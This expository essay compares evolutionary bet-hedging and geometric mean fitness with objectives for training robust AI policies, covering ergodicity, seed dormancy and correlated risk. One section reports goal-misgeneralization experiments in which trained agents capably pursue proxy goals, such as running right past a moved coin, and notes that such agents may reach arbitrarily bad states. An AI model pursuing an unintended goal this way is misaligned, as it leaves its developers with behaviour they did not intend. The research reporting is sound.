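# Geometric mean fitness and bet-hedging as criteria for robust AI policies

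## What it means to reward the average case

In evolutionary biology, geometric mean fitness measures how fast a lineage multiplies when good and bad years alternate. Because growth compounds, one disastrous year can wipe out the gains of several good ones, so a lineage may do better in the long run by giving up some average success to do less badly in its worst years. Biologists call this bet-hedging. AI developers face a related problem. They usually train a system to do well on average across many practice situations, but such a system can still fail badly in a rare or new one. Geometric mean fitness is one candidate for a better standard. Economists, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed others, which differ in which failures they penalize and how much they reduce ordinary performance.

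### Objectives as ways of combining outcomes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, and its return is the total reward the agent collects in one run. A condition is a state of the world that may arise in deployment, such as an icy road or a warehouse bin with oddly stacked objects. In simulated training environments, researchers call a condition a level. The training distribution is how often each level occurs in training, and the deployment distribution is how often each condition occurs in use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework and models the move from training to deployment as a change from one distribution to the other.

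Running a policy in every condition gives a list of returns, one for each condition. One policy seldom beats another in every condition, so a developer choosing between them needs a rule, called the objective, that turns each list into a single number. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) showed that choosing an objective closely matches an older subject, the theory of decisions under ignorance. Training on randomly generated environments corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all conditions as equally likely. Training against an adversary that builds the environment where the policy does worst corresponds to maximin, which selects the policy whose worst outcome is best.

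The usual average-case objective is to choose the policy with the highest expected return over a fixed distribution of conditions. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that standard textbooks define the aim of reinforcement learning this way. Post-training, the stage that shapes a language model's answers, has the same kind of objective, with prompts as the conditions. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes it as a search for the policy with the highest expected reward over a distribution of prompts.

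Suppose one policy scores 10 in nine conditions out of ten and 1 in the tenth, while another scores 8 in all ten. The first ranks higher under the average-case objective because its mean score is 9.1 rather than 8, but the second ranks higher under maximin because its lowest score is 8 rather than 1.

### Three averages

People confuse at least three meanings of "average". The example above uses an average over kinds of conditions. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot whose owners might send it to either a small town or a big city. The risk of someone destroying the robot differs between the two, and so does the best way to behave, so a policy that maximizes the average over both places may not be the best policy for either. Averaging does no harm if the robot can tell where it is, because a single policy can then contain both behaviors.

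Expected value is the average outcome across a very large number of identical copies of an agent, with chance acting on each copy separately. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, grant that this average can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources, but they object that a lone decision-maker belongs to no such group. An AI company does have the copies, since it can run one model in millions of places at once. Whether the average is then a suitable criterion depends on whether the gains of some copies can make up for the losses of others. Running many copies also makes rare events routine. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that when people query a model billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviors will occur. At one harmful answer per hundred million queries, a billion daily queries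 would produce about ten harmful answers.

The remaining average is taken over time, along a single run. A process is ergodic when its average along one long run equals its average over many parallel runs, so the choice between them makes no practical difference. Baumann and colleagues illustrate a non-ergodic process with their delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. Averaged over many copies making one trip each, the direct route earns about 89 points and the safe route 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

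This example is a slightly weaker objection to expected value than it looks. If we add up the expected points over a whole sequence of trips, counting none after the robot is destroyed, the safe route has the higher total from the twenty-third trip onward. The mistake came from judging one trip at a time, and a longer horizon corrects it, although in some games no horizon does.

### The coin toss

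Peters and Gell-Mann give the best-known one. A player tosses a fair coin again and again. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails removes 40%. The player stakes everything in every round, so that the fraction staked, f, is 1. Starting from 100, two rounds can go four equally likely ways:

| Tosses | Wealth after two rounds |
|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 225 |
| Heads, tails | 90 |
| Tails, heads | 90 |
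| Tails, tails | 36 |

The mean of the four is 110.25, which is 5% growth per round, compounded. Three of the four players have nevertheless lost money.

The discrepancy arises because the arithmetic and geometric means differ. The arithmetic mean is the sum of each outcome times its probability, here 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.05. The geometric mean is the exponential of the outcomes' average logarithm. For two equally likely outcomes, it is the square root of their product, here √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the growth rate, here about −0.053 per round.

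*Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) uses the law of large numbers to explain why the smaller number determines a single player's long-run outcome. Over many rounds, heads and tails turn up in nearly equal proportion, and each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 0.9, regardless of order. A player's wealth therefore shrinks by about 5% a round and approaches zero almost surely, while the mean over all players grows by 5% a round.

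Expected and median wealth diverge quickly. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth of a player who began with 100 is about 13,150, while the median player holds roughly 0.5. About 14% of players are ahead after 100 rounds, and roughly one in 7,000 after 1,000 rounds. More than half of the total expected wealth after 100 rounds is held by players who threw at least 71 heads, about 16 in a million. A longer game makes matters worse, because maximizing expected wealth means betting the full stake however long the game lasts.

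Chance would not produce this result without compounding. Peters and Gell-Mann also repeat the gamble additively, so that each round the player wins or loses a fixed sum, such as 50 or 40, regardless of current wealth. The average gain is then 5 per round, and a single player with enough credit to survive losing streaks does collect about 5 per round over many rounds. There is therefore a special reason to use the geometric mean only where outcomes multiply, as with reinvested wealth or the size of a breeding population. Staking only part of one's wealth also changes the result, and Kelly betting deals with choosing the best fraction to stake. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms also lose at the multiplicative gamble.

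A similar danger can arise wherever a few results are enormous. Sheng and Baumann (2025) warn in *Beyond expected value* that when rewards have heavy tails, maximizing the expected value can yield policies that do exceptionally well in a few cases and fail in all the others. The geometric mean penalizes such policies. Of the two policies above, the one with nine 10s and a 1 has a geometric mean of 7.94, just below the steady policy's 8. But a single possible outcome of zero, however improbable, makes the geometric mean zero, and negative outcomes leave it undefined. Because the criterion is so severe, using it requires a justification in each new setting.

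### Two kinds of brittleness

Rewarding average performance can be enough when no small number of decisions matters much and developers can retrain the system on new data before the damage accumulates. The essay *low stakes alignment* describes this case. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, k the delay before retraining takes effect, and T the number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision would then approach zero. The supporting theorem covers only convex problems, and the essay offers a heuristic argument for neural networks. The guarantee is weak if ρ is large because a single decision can do irreversible harm, or if k is large because nobody notices the problem in time.

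A good average score is also weak evidence of how a policy will perform in unfamiliar conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot policies on tabletop tasks, first in conditions close to training and then after changes to things like object positions, camera views and instructions. Success rates fell from 64–98% to 34–71% when the changes were made before the task began. Two of the policies, FastWAM and MolmoAct2, had nearly equal success rates at first, 97.8% and 97.2%, but these fell to 55.9% and 71.2%.

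Such failures come in two kinds, which call for different remedies. In the first, the policy suffers a heavy loss because it cannot handle a rare condition, as when a robot drops an object or a car skids. The average-case objective barely penalizes this because it weights each condition by its frequency. A failure confined to one level in a thousand can lower the average by at most a thousandth of the range between the best and worst returns.

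In the other kind of failure, the policy remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it, dodged the obstacles as skillfully as before, and ran to the end. A second agent, trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner, went to that corner when the cheese lay somewhere else. "Go right" and "go to the corner" are proxy goals, which call for the same behavior as the intended goal in most training situations but not in some others. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues place the contrast within an earlier distinction between benign failures, where the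 agent is inept, and malign ones, where it capably pursues an unintended objective. Langosco and colleagues think the capable kind may be more dangerous, since a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an inept one risks only accidents.

Behavior alone does not always show whether a policy has learned a proxy goal. Some policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reached for the place where an object usually stood in training, though the object had moved. That looks like a proxy goal, but it could equally be a memorized motion, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that such observations do not establish the mechanism. For choosing an objective, it matters more whether the losses occur in training. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes helps with rare losses that do, but if the coin never moves in training, running right produces no bad outcomes to weight.

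### Known and unknown odds

The coin toss is a case of known variation, because the odds are known even though nobody can predict the next toss. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) contrasts this with Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which the distribution of outcomes is unknown. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) applies the same distinction to reinforcement learning, calling the two cases decision-making under risk and decision-making under ignorance.

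*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) illustrates the difference with an agent choosing between two slot-machine arms. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process resets both probabilities before every pull, so the agent cannot learn anything about the next pull from past ones. Computing either the expected payout or the geometric mean requires a further assumption about the odds. Maximin picks the second arm without that assumption, because its chance of paying out is at least 0.4, compared with at least 0.3 for the first. Treating every condition as equally likely would make the expected payout computable, but the answer would then depend on how finely someone happened to divide up the conditions.

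Maximin still requires a list of the conditions, as does minimax regret, which chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best achievable return. That leaves the problem of conditions nobody thought to list, which *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls unknown unknowns. The paper argues that evolution meets them by open-ended invention rather than by optimizing a fixed quantity. If that is right, the geometric mean captures only the part of organisms' robustness that deals with variation whose odds are stable enough to shape a lineage over many generations.

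Training for robustness often lowers average reward under the conditions assumed in training, as an experiment in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) shows. Four agents each chose a safe or a risky action, and the more of them took the risk, the likelier they were to fall into a trap. Under the conditions assumed in training, agents trained for average reward earned 0.392, while agents trained for robustness earned 0.338, about 14% less. When the experimenters raised the probability of a trap when all four took the risk from 60% to 100%, the averages were 0.063 and 0.277. The robust agents overtook the others about a quarter of the way through that increase. However, robust training doesn't fully protect agents from disturbances. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 standard and robust algorithms under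 220 kinds and degrees of disturbance. Both groups did worse as the disturbances grew, and the robust group's lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest to 5.1 under the most severe.

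## Geometric mean fitness and what it predicts

The size of a lineage, meaning an organism and all its descendants, changes like the wealth of a gambler who stakes everything on every coin toss. It is multiplied each year by a new factor, which is large in a good year and small in a bad one. Biologists call this factor fitness, and it is the average number of individuals next year for each individual alive now. A population of 100 plants becomes 120 at a fitness of 1.2 and 60 at a fitness of 0.6.

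### From yearly factors to a growth rate

Suppose a lineage starts with N₀ members and multiplies by R₁ in its first year, R₂ in its second, and so on. After t years its size is

N_t = N₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × R_t

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by t turns the sum into an average:

(1/t) log(N_t / N₀) = (log R₁ + log R₂ + … + log R_t) / t

If each year is an independent draw from a fixed mixture of good and bad years, then by the law of large numbers the average on the right approaches m, the expected value of log R. This m is the lineage's growth rate, and its exponential is geometric mean fitness. The logarithm appears only because growth is multiplicative, so the derivation does not depend on log utility or any other view about what is worth having.

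When two lineages live through the same years, the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes, divided by t, approaches the difference between their growth rates. However small that difference is, the ratio grows without limit, and the lineage with the higher average logarithm becomes nearly the whole population. Crowding does not change this as long as it scales both lineages' factors equally, because a common multiplier cancels out of the ratio. For the same reason, fitness values in such examples often only need to be right relative to one another. In *Bet-hedging*, for example, Starrfelt and Kokko (2012) let a fitness of 1 stand for 100 seeds.

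Lewontin and Cohen (1969) applied this to extinction in *On population growth in a randomly varying environment*. When growth factors vary independently between generations, the logarithm of population size follows a normal distribution whose mean shifts by m each generation. Expected population size can then grow without limit while the probability of extinction approaches one, much as expected wealth grows in the coin toss while nearly every player is ruined.

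Biologists often give a shorter justification, that fitness multiplies over time. Brown and Venable (1986), in *Evolutionary Ecology of Seed-Bank Annuals in Temporally Varying Environments*, make this argument, as does Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, who traces the use of the geometric mean under risk to Bernoulli's 1738 paper. Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, rightly object that multiplication is not enough. The expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values, so multiplication alone leads back to the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean appears only when we ask what will almost certainly happen to a lineage, rather than what happens on average across all its possible histories. The first question is usually the relevant one for evolution, since only one of those histories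 takes place.

### The mean minus half the variance

A standard approximation shows how much average success is worth giving up for steadiness. Let μ be the arithmetic mean of the yearly factors and σ² their variance. Write each factor as μ(1 + x), where x is that year's proportional deviation from the mean, and replace log(1 + x) with the first two terms of its series, x − x²/2. The x terms average to zero, which leaves

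m ≈ log μ − σ²/(2μ²)

or, for the geometric mean itself, about μ − σ²/(2μ). When the factors are near 1, log μ is close to μ − 1, so the growth rate is roughly the mean net growth minus half the variance. For the coin toss this gives 0.05 − 0.101 = −0.051, against a true value of −0.053.

Stearns compares a lineage whose members leave 2 and 3 offspring in alternate generations with one whose members leave 1 and 4, so both average 2.5. After six generations, a single founder has 216 descendants in the steadier lineage and 64 in the other. The approximation gives geometric means of 2.45 and 2.05, and the true values are 2.449 and 2.

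The error grows with the size of the deviations. Stearns reports a test of five approximations to the geometric mean on 233 series of stock values, in which all five came well within 1% of the true value. But populations sometimes lose nearly everything in a single period, which stocks rarely do. Okabe and Yoshimura give the example of a cabbage butterfly that can lay its eggs in a rich habitat where grazing cows sometimes destroy them. Its growth factor is 5 with probability 2/3 and 0.005 with probability 1/3. The approximation gives a geometric mean of about 2.5, suggesting explosive growth, but the true value is 0.5, so the population typically halves every generation. The discrepancy comes from the grazed years, when the logarithm of the growth factor divided by its arithmetic mean is −6.5 but the two-term series gives −1.5.

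The butterfly can also lay in a poor habitat where the factor is always 0.7. A population that used only one of the habitats would die out, because both geometric means are below 1. But if a female and her descendants lay 62% of their eggs in the rich habitat and the rest in the poor one, their lineage has a geometric mean of about 1.45. The eggs in the poor habitat raise the lineage's factor in a grazed year from 0.005 to 0.27, and in other years the lineage still multiplies by about 3.4.

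### Seeds that wait

The criterion became established in biology largely through a puzzle about desert plants. An annual plant lives for one season, yet many of its seeds lie dormant in the soil through years when they could have sprouted. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out what fraction of seeds should germinate each year to maximize the long-term growth rate.

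Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, set out a simple version. Good years occur with probability p. A seed that germinates in a good year yields Y new seeds, and one that germinates in a bad year yields none. A dormant seed is still viable a year later with probability V. If a fraction f germinates, the seed population multiplies by fY + (1 − f)V in a good year and by (1 − f)V in a bad one. The growth rate is therefore

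m = p log(fY + (1 − f)V) + (1 − p) log((1 − f)V)

Setting its derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best fraction,

f* = (pY − V)/(Y − V)

provided that pY exceeds V. If it does not, no seed should germinate.

Take p = 0.6, Y = 4 and V = 0.8 as an illustration:

| Fraction germinating, f | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
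| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 0.50 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| 0.75 | 3.20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.90 | 3.68 | 0.08 | 2.24 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.40 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean keeps rising until all the seeds germinate, but the geometric mean peaks when half of them do. At that point the arithmetic mean is a third below its maximum. Over ten typical years, six good and four bad, a lineage that germinates half its seeds grows almost fivefold. Germinating 90% is about as bad in the long run as germinating none.

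As yields grow, the best fraction to germinate approaches the frequency of good years. With Y = 40 in the same example, f* is 0.59, close to p = 0.6. Dormancy helps under narrower conditions when germination in a bad year still produces a few seeds. Brown and Venable restate Cohen's rule that some but not all seeds should germinate when the arithmetic mean of the yields is above V and their harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average reciprocal, is below V. In the example, that requires a bad-year yield below about 0.36 seeds per germinated seed, so a seed bank helps only if bad years are very bad. A plant that yielded half a seed per germinated seed in a drought would do best to germinate all its seeds.

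Field evidence supports the model. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* reports that researchers have clearly demonstrated bet-hedging through delayed germination in these plants. Law and Xue add that a smaller fraction of seeds tends to germinate where the local environment varies more.

A seed bank also changes which other traits selection favors. In Brown and Venable's model, plants can evolve to do better in good years at the expense of bad ones. Dormant seeds reduce a lineage's losses in bad years, so a lower germination fraction favors more specialization on good years, which in turn favors an even lower germination fraction. A well-hedged lineage may therefore consist of plants that do poorly in bad years.

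The formula for f* also assumes that seeds have no information about the coming year. Law and Xue simulated an environment in which runs of good years lasted five years on average and runs of bad years usually lasted about five. A seed's age then partly indicates whether a bad run is likely to be over, and lineages whose germination fraction depended on age grew faster than those with any constant fraction. When the years were independent, making germination depend on age gave no advantage.

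### Two specialists and a mixture

A sacrifice of average success far smaller than the seed bank's can still decide the outcome. In a much-used example from a 1989 article by Tom Philippi and Jon Seger, good and bad years are equally likely. Specialist A does best in good years and specialist B in bad ones. Another genotype produces both types in equal numbers every year. Biologists call this mixture diversified hedging, while conservative hedging uses one all-purpose type.

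| Genotype | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Specialist B | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Equal mix | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.795 | 0.795 |

The mix has a lower arithmetic mean than B but a higher geometric mean. Under the approximation, B's fitness variance of 0.04 puts its geometric mean 0.04/(2 × 0.8) = 0.025 below its arithmetic mean. The mix has almost no variance, and its arithmetic mean is only 0.005 lower than B's. Starrfelt and Kokko put the best proportion of type A at 44%, although the gain over an even split is less than 0.001.

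The mix has the higher geometric mean, but it can take a long time to pull ahead of B. Relative to B, the mix grows by a third in every good year and shrinks by 21% in every bad one. If both start at the same size and we ignore luck in individual reproduction, the probability that the mix is ahead is about 62% after 10 years, 82% after 100 years and 99.9% after 1,000. Stearns warns that where fitness varies little and very bad years are rare, risk-prone types may outcompete cautious ones for hundreds or even thousands of generations.

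### Growth and survival

Biologists have often treated a high geometric mean as a sign that a lineage will survive. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) tested this with simulations in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*. Each generation's growth factor was drawn at random from two values. Multiplying a population by positive factors never brings it exactly to zero, so they built two models that count whole individuals. In the first, an individual's number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with the current growth factor as its mean, so a higher factor lowers the chance of leaving no offspring. In the second, individuals have zero, one or two offspring, and the chance of having none is 30% whatever the growth factor. Populations started with 100 individuals, and most comparisons counted how many of 10,000 simulated populations were still alive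 at generation 100.

In one example, the growth factor was 0.76 with probability 0.33 and 1.16 otherwise. The geometric mean is about 1.009, so a population that avoids extinction should grow in the long run. About a quarter of the populations still died out within 100 generations.

When Okabe and colleagues held the arithmetic mean at 1.005 and made the factors more variable, survival fell along with the geometric mean, as the standard view predicts. But when they held the geometric mean at 0.95, survival rose as the factors became more variable. It should have stayed the same if the geometric mean determined survival.

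This looks paradoxical, because variance is what bet-hedgers pay to avoid. A formula from Okabe and Yoshimura's earlier article helps to explain it. Let K be the size below which a population counts as lost, and s the standard deviation of the logarithm of the growth factor. By the central limit theorem, the chance of being above K after t generations is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable falls below

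z = (log(N₀/K) + mt) / (s√t)

Greater variance increases s and so pulls z toward zero. That lowers the chance of survival if z is positive and raises it if z is negative. A growing population has a positive z, so it is more likely to survive with less variance. In a shrinking population, z starts out positive and turns negative once the population's typical path drops below K. From then on, a population survives only if it has been unusually lucky, which is more likely when variance is higher.

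With 100 starters, K = 1 and a geometric mean of 0.95, the formula puts the change at about generation 90, just before the count at generation 100. Okabe and colleagues also compared three populations with a geometric mean of 0.775, for which the formula gives about generation 18. In their simulation, the population with the most variable factors, 0.5 and 1.2, had the best survival from about generation 15. The formula leaves out chance in individual reproduction, so it matches the results only approximately, but it explains the direction of both.

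Okabe and colleagues also reran the Philippi and Seger example, with a million runs. The mix survived best until about generation 30, but after generation 40 specialist B was ahead of it. They conclude that the example does not support a long-term advantage for hedging, though they note that the differences are extremely small.

This result is weaker evidence against the original argument than it seems. Taken literally, fitness values of 0.58 to 1.00 mean that all these populations are dying out. By generation 40 the expected number of individuals per population is about 0.013 for B and 0.010 for the mix, so at most about 1.3% of populations of either kind can still exist. The reversal is about which genotype has more survivors left as both die out. Philippi and Seger were writing about competition, where only relative fitness matters. Multiplying all the fitness values by 1.5 would keep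 the geometric means in the same order, and neither genotype would be bound to go extinct.

In another of their tests, which is harder to dismiss, offspring could go to a risky habitat, with growth factors of 0.7 and 1.2, or to a steady one with a factor of 0.98. Survival was highest for a mixture of the two, as the geometric mean predicts, but the best mixture depended on the generation at which the researchers counted survivors. So no single number can rank strategies correctly for every time horizon.

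Okabe and Yoshimura had earlier proposed the ratio m/s as a better guide to survival. For the cabbage butterfly, the ratio is highest when 41% of the eggs go to the rich habitat, while the growth rate is highest at 62%. Choosing 41% lowers the geometric mean from 1.45 to about 1.36, but it also lowers the chance that the lineage becomes very small. The ratio is only a rough guide, because it relies on the central limit theorem in the tail of the distribution, where the theorem is least accurate.

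None of this affects Lewontin and Cohen's theorem. Of two lineages whose numbers stay large, the one with the higher geometric mean fitness almost surely comes to dominate, given unlimited time. But a lineage's chance of lasting 100 generations depends on its starting numbers and variability as well as its growth rate.

### Finite horizons and small populations

Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, addressed the same difficulties but judged the growth rate more favorably. They proved that when two lineages follow different strategies, one stays ahead for good after a finite number of generations, which was somewhat above 500 in one simulated comparison. Before then, the lineage with the higher growth rate can fall behind, or suffer a drawdown (a large fall in numbers) that ends in extinction.

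They therefore treated evolution as a contest between two lineages over a fixed number of generations. A lineage wins if it stays above an extinction threshold and its rival either falls to the threshold or finishes smaller. The best strategy depends on the rival and the horizon, and it may not be the one that maximizes growth. But when extinction risk is low, maximizing growth is the only symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies, whatever the horizon. If both lineages do it, neither can improve its chances by switching. The result gives the criterion some support over short periods, but only in head-to-head competition where extinction is unlikely.

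*Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis, 2026) simulates how strategies evolve when extinction is a serious possibility. Each individual is either a fast-growing type that dies quickly in harsh periods or a slow-growing type that mostly survives them. Parents pass on their probability of producing the fast type, which occasionally mutates. The population can never exceed its starting size. With a limit of 100 individuals, growth was highest when about 80% of offspring were the fast type, while extinction was least likely when almost none were. The share that evolved fell between these two values. As the researchers raised the limit, the evolved strategy moved toward the one that maximizes growth.

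They explain the shift by how extinction risk and the advantage of faster growth change with population size. A harsh period causes extinction only if it lasts long enough to wear down the whole population. The required time grows only with the logarithm of population size, but the probability of a harsh period falls exponentially with its length, so the extinction rate falls as a power of population size. They estimate that the competitive advantage of faster growth rises exponentially with population size, so it outweighs the risk of extinction in large populations. This heuristic estimate reproduced the overall pattern in the simulations, but for another set of growth and death rates it understated how large a population must be before faster growth is favored.

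Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, found that natural selection can work against bet-hedgers in small populations and in favor of them in large ones, which seems to conflict with the findings of Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues. The pattern appeared when they applied their model to published data on an annual poppy and on *Salmonella* bacteria that survive antibiotics by going dormant. However, they studied whether a hedging genotype spreads at the expense of its competitors, whereas Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues also let whole populations die out and start again. Hedgers probably do worse against competitors in a small population because chance can eliminate one genotype before a bad year gives the hedger an advantage. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* similarly argues that when an environment occurs only rarely, selection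 may be too weak to produce the mixture that maximizes the geometric mean.

For such cases, Proulx and Day recommend looking at the probability of fixation, the chance that a genotype eventually takes over the population. This probability accounts for population size and luck, which the geometric mean leaves out, but it must be calculated separately for each population and set of competitors.

### A single zero

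A growth factor of zero means extinction for a lineage, so any chance of one reduces its geometric mean fitness to zero. Rees (1994) describes an annual plant without dormancy in a place where reproduction sometimes fails completely. The plant has the highest possible arithmetic mean growth, but it dies out in the first year of failure. *A Model of the Effect of Uncertainty on the C elegans L2/L2d*, which discusses nematode worms, observes more generally that when all members of a population face the same risk, a decision that might wipe out the population is never optimal, however large the potential gain.

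This severity makes sense over an unlimited time, because any event with a fixed yearly probability eventually happens, but over shorter periods it can produce absurd rankings. Suppose one lineage doubles every year but has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of being wiped out, while another halves every year with no such risk. The doubling lineage has a 99% chance of surviving a century. The halving lineage, starting from 100 members, is down to its last member within seven years. Yet the halving lineage ranks higher, because its geometric mean is 0.5 and the doubling lineage's is 0. The geometric mean is also zero whether the annual chance of total loss is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 2.

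The geometric mean penalizes near-total losses much less than total ones. If a lineage doubles in 99 years out of 100 and loses all but a millionth of its members in the remaining year, its geometric mean is still 1.73. For the mean to fall below 1, the bad year would have to leave fewer than two members in every 10³⁰. No real population is that large, so a loss that the formula treats as survivable would in practice be extinction. This happens because the formula allows population size to be any positive number. In the Poisson model, three remaining individuals with a growth factor of 0.76 have about a 10% chance of leaving no offspring, although the factor is well above zero. Tal and Tran's extinction threshold addresses this by counting a lineage as lost once it falls to a chosen size, but the ranking of strategies can depend on which size is chosen.

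## Two ways to hedge, and why shared risk matters

The equal mix in the Philippi and Seger example is a diversified hedger, a genotype that produces different types so that some suit any given year. In conservative hedging, every individual does tolerably well in any year. Starrfelt and Kokko add a conservative hedger to the example, a generalist with a fitness of 0.785 in every year. Its arithmetic mean is lower than either specialist's, but its geometric mean is higher, so in a large population it would eventually replace both. The mix, with a geometric mean of 0.795, would in turn replace the generalist.

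### What does not count as hedging

Biologists usually count a trait as bet-hedging only if it lowers arithmetic mean fitness while also reducing the variance in fitness. Many plausible cases fail this test. Starrfelt and Kokko mention female frogs that spawn in several nests, which looks like insurance against the failure of any one nest. But these females also had more offspring on average, so hedging isn't needed to explain the habit. Whether a trait passes can also depend on which alternative it is compared with. The equal mix is a hedge when it replaces specialist B, which has a higher arithmetic mean, but it is simply an improvement over specialist A, whose arithmetic mean is lower.

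Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, distinguishes hedging from plasticity, in which an organism senses the conditions and adjusts to them. A plant that could tell which kind of year was coming would grow into the right specialist and have a fitness of 1 every year, which no hedger in the example can match. Hedging is a second-best response for organisms without a reliable cue.

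Caution in an individual is often not hedging either. A small bird in winter needs fat to survive the night, but fat makes it slower to escape predators. When night temperatures vary more, the bird does best to carry extra fat, because running out is worse for it than being slightly too heavy. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, call this insurance. It raises the bird's average fitness, so it fails the strict test for hedging. Hedging would be any caution beyond what is best on average that helps only because it reduces the whole lineage's losses in the worst years.

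Variation among individuals is also not enough to count as bet-hedging, because members of a genotype can differ through accidents of development that bring no benefit. In *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) complain that biologists often explain such variation as diversified hedging without checking whether it steadies the genotype's fitness while lowering its mean. The definition of bet-hedging is also still disputed, and *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024) criticizes both the orthodox version and a more liberal rival.

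### Whose variance counts

Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, showed that the variance that matters is the variance in a genotype's success. It depends on how much each individual's success varies and how strongly the successes of different individuals are correlated.

Let s² be the variance of one copy's outcome and r the correlation between the outcomes of any two copies. The average outcome of n copies then has the variance

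s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the n outcomes, which contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average. As n grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero, leaving rs². Frank describes this limit as an effective number of independent copies, equal to 1/r. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million copies has no less variance than the average of ten independent ones.

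For a large population, the approximation from the previous section therefore becomes μ − rs²/(2μ). If each individual's luck is independent of the others', r is zero and the genotype's geometric mean equals its arithmetic mean. Conservative hedging works by reducing s², and diversified hedging mainly by reducing r. In the Philippi and Seger example, a single plant of the mixed genotype has a fitness variance of 0.042, slightly more than the 0.040 of specialist B. But the correlation between two plants' fitness is 1 for B and below 0.001 for the mix.

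The coin toss shows the effect in its purest form. Suppose that n copies of a gambler pool their wealth after every round, divide it equally and stake it all again. Direct calculation gives these long-run growth factors per round:

| Number of copies | Separate coins | One shared coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.949 |
| 3 | 1.016 | 0.949 |
| 10 | 1.040 | 0.949 |
| 100 | 1.049 | 0.949 |

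With separate coins, three copies are enough to turn a losing game into a winning one, and a hundred copies grow at nearly the arithmetic mean of 1.05 per round. Extra copies make no difference if they all share one coin. Cases in between can be modeled by having each copy follow a common coin with probability √r and its own coin otherwise, so that any two copies have a correlation of r. A very large group then grows by a factor of √(1.1025 − 0.2025r) per round, and breaks even when r is about 0.51.

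The gamblers need to pool their winnings because a lucky one who keeps hers must stake them all on her next coin. Without pooling, each gambler's wealth is typically multiplied by 0.949 each round, however many others are playing. Plants don't need to pool if their risks are local, because when a plant leaves three seedlings, each faces its own separate risk.

### How far a bad year reaches

Most risks in nature are partly shared. Starrfelt and Kokko vary how much risk is shared in the Philippi and Seger example by letting some patches of ground have good-year conditions while others have bad-year conditions. If a quarter of the patches are good in some years and three-quarters in others, the correlation in fitness between plants of one specialist type falls from 1 to 0.25, and the best share of type A falls from 44% to about 30%. If half the patches are good every year, the best share is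 zero, because each type's average fitness no longer varies between years and specialist B has the highest arithmetic mean.

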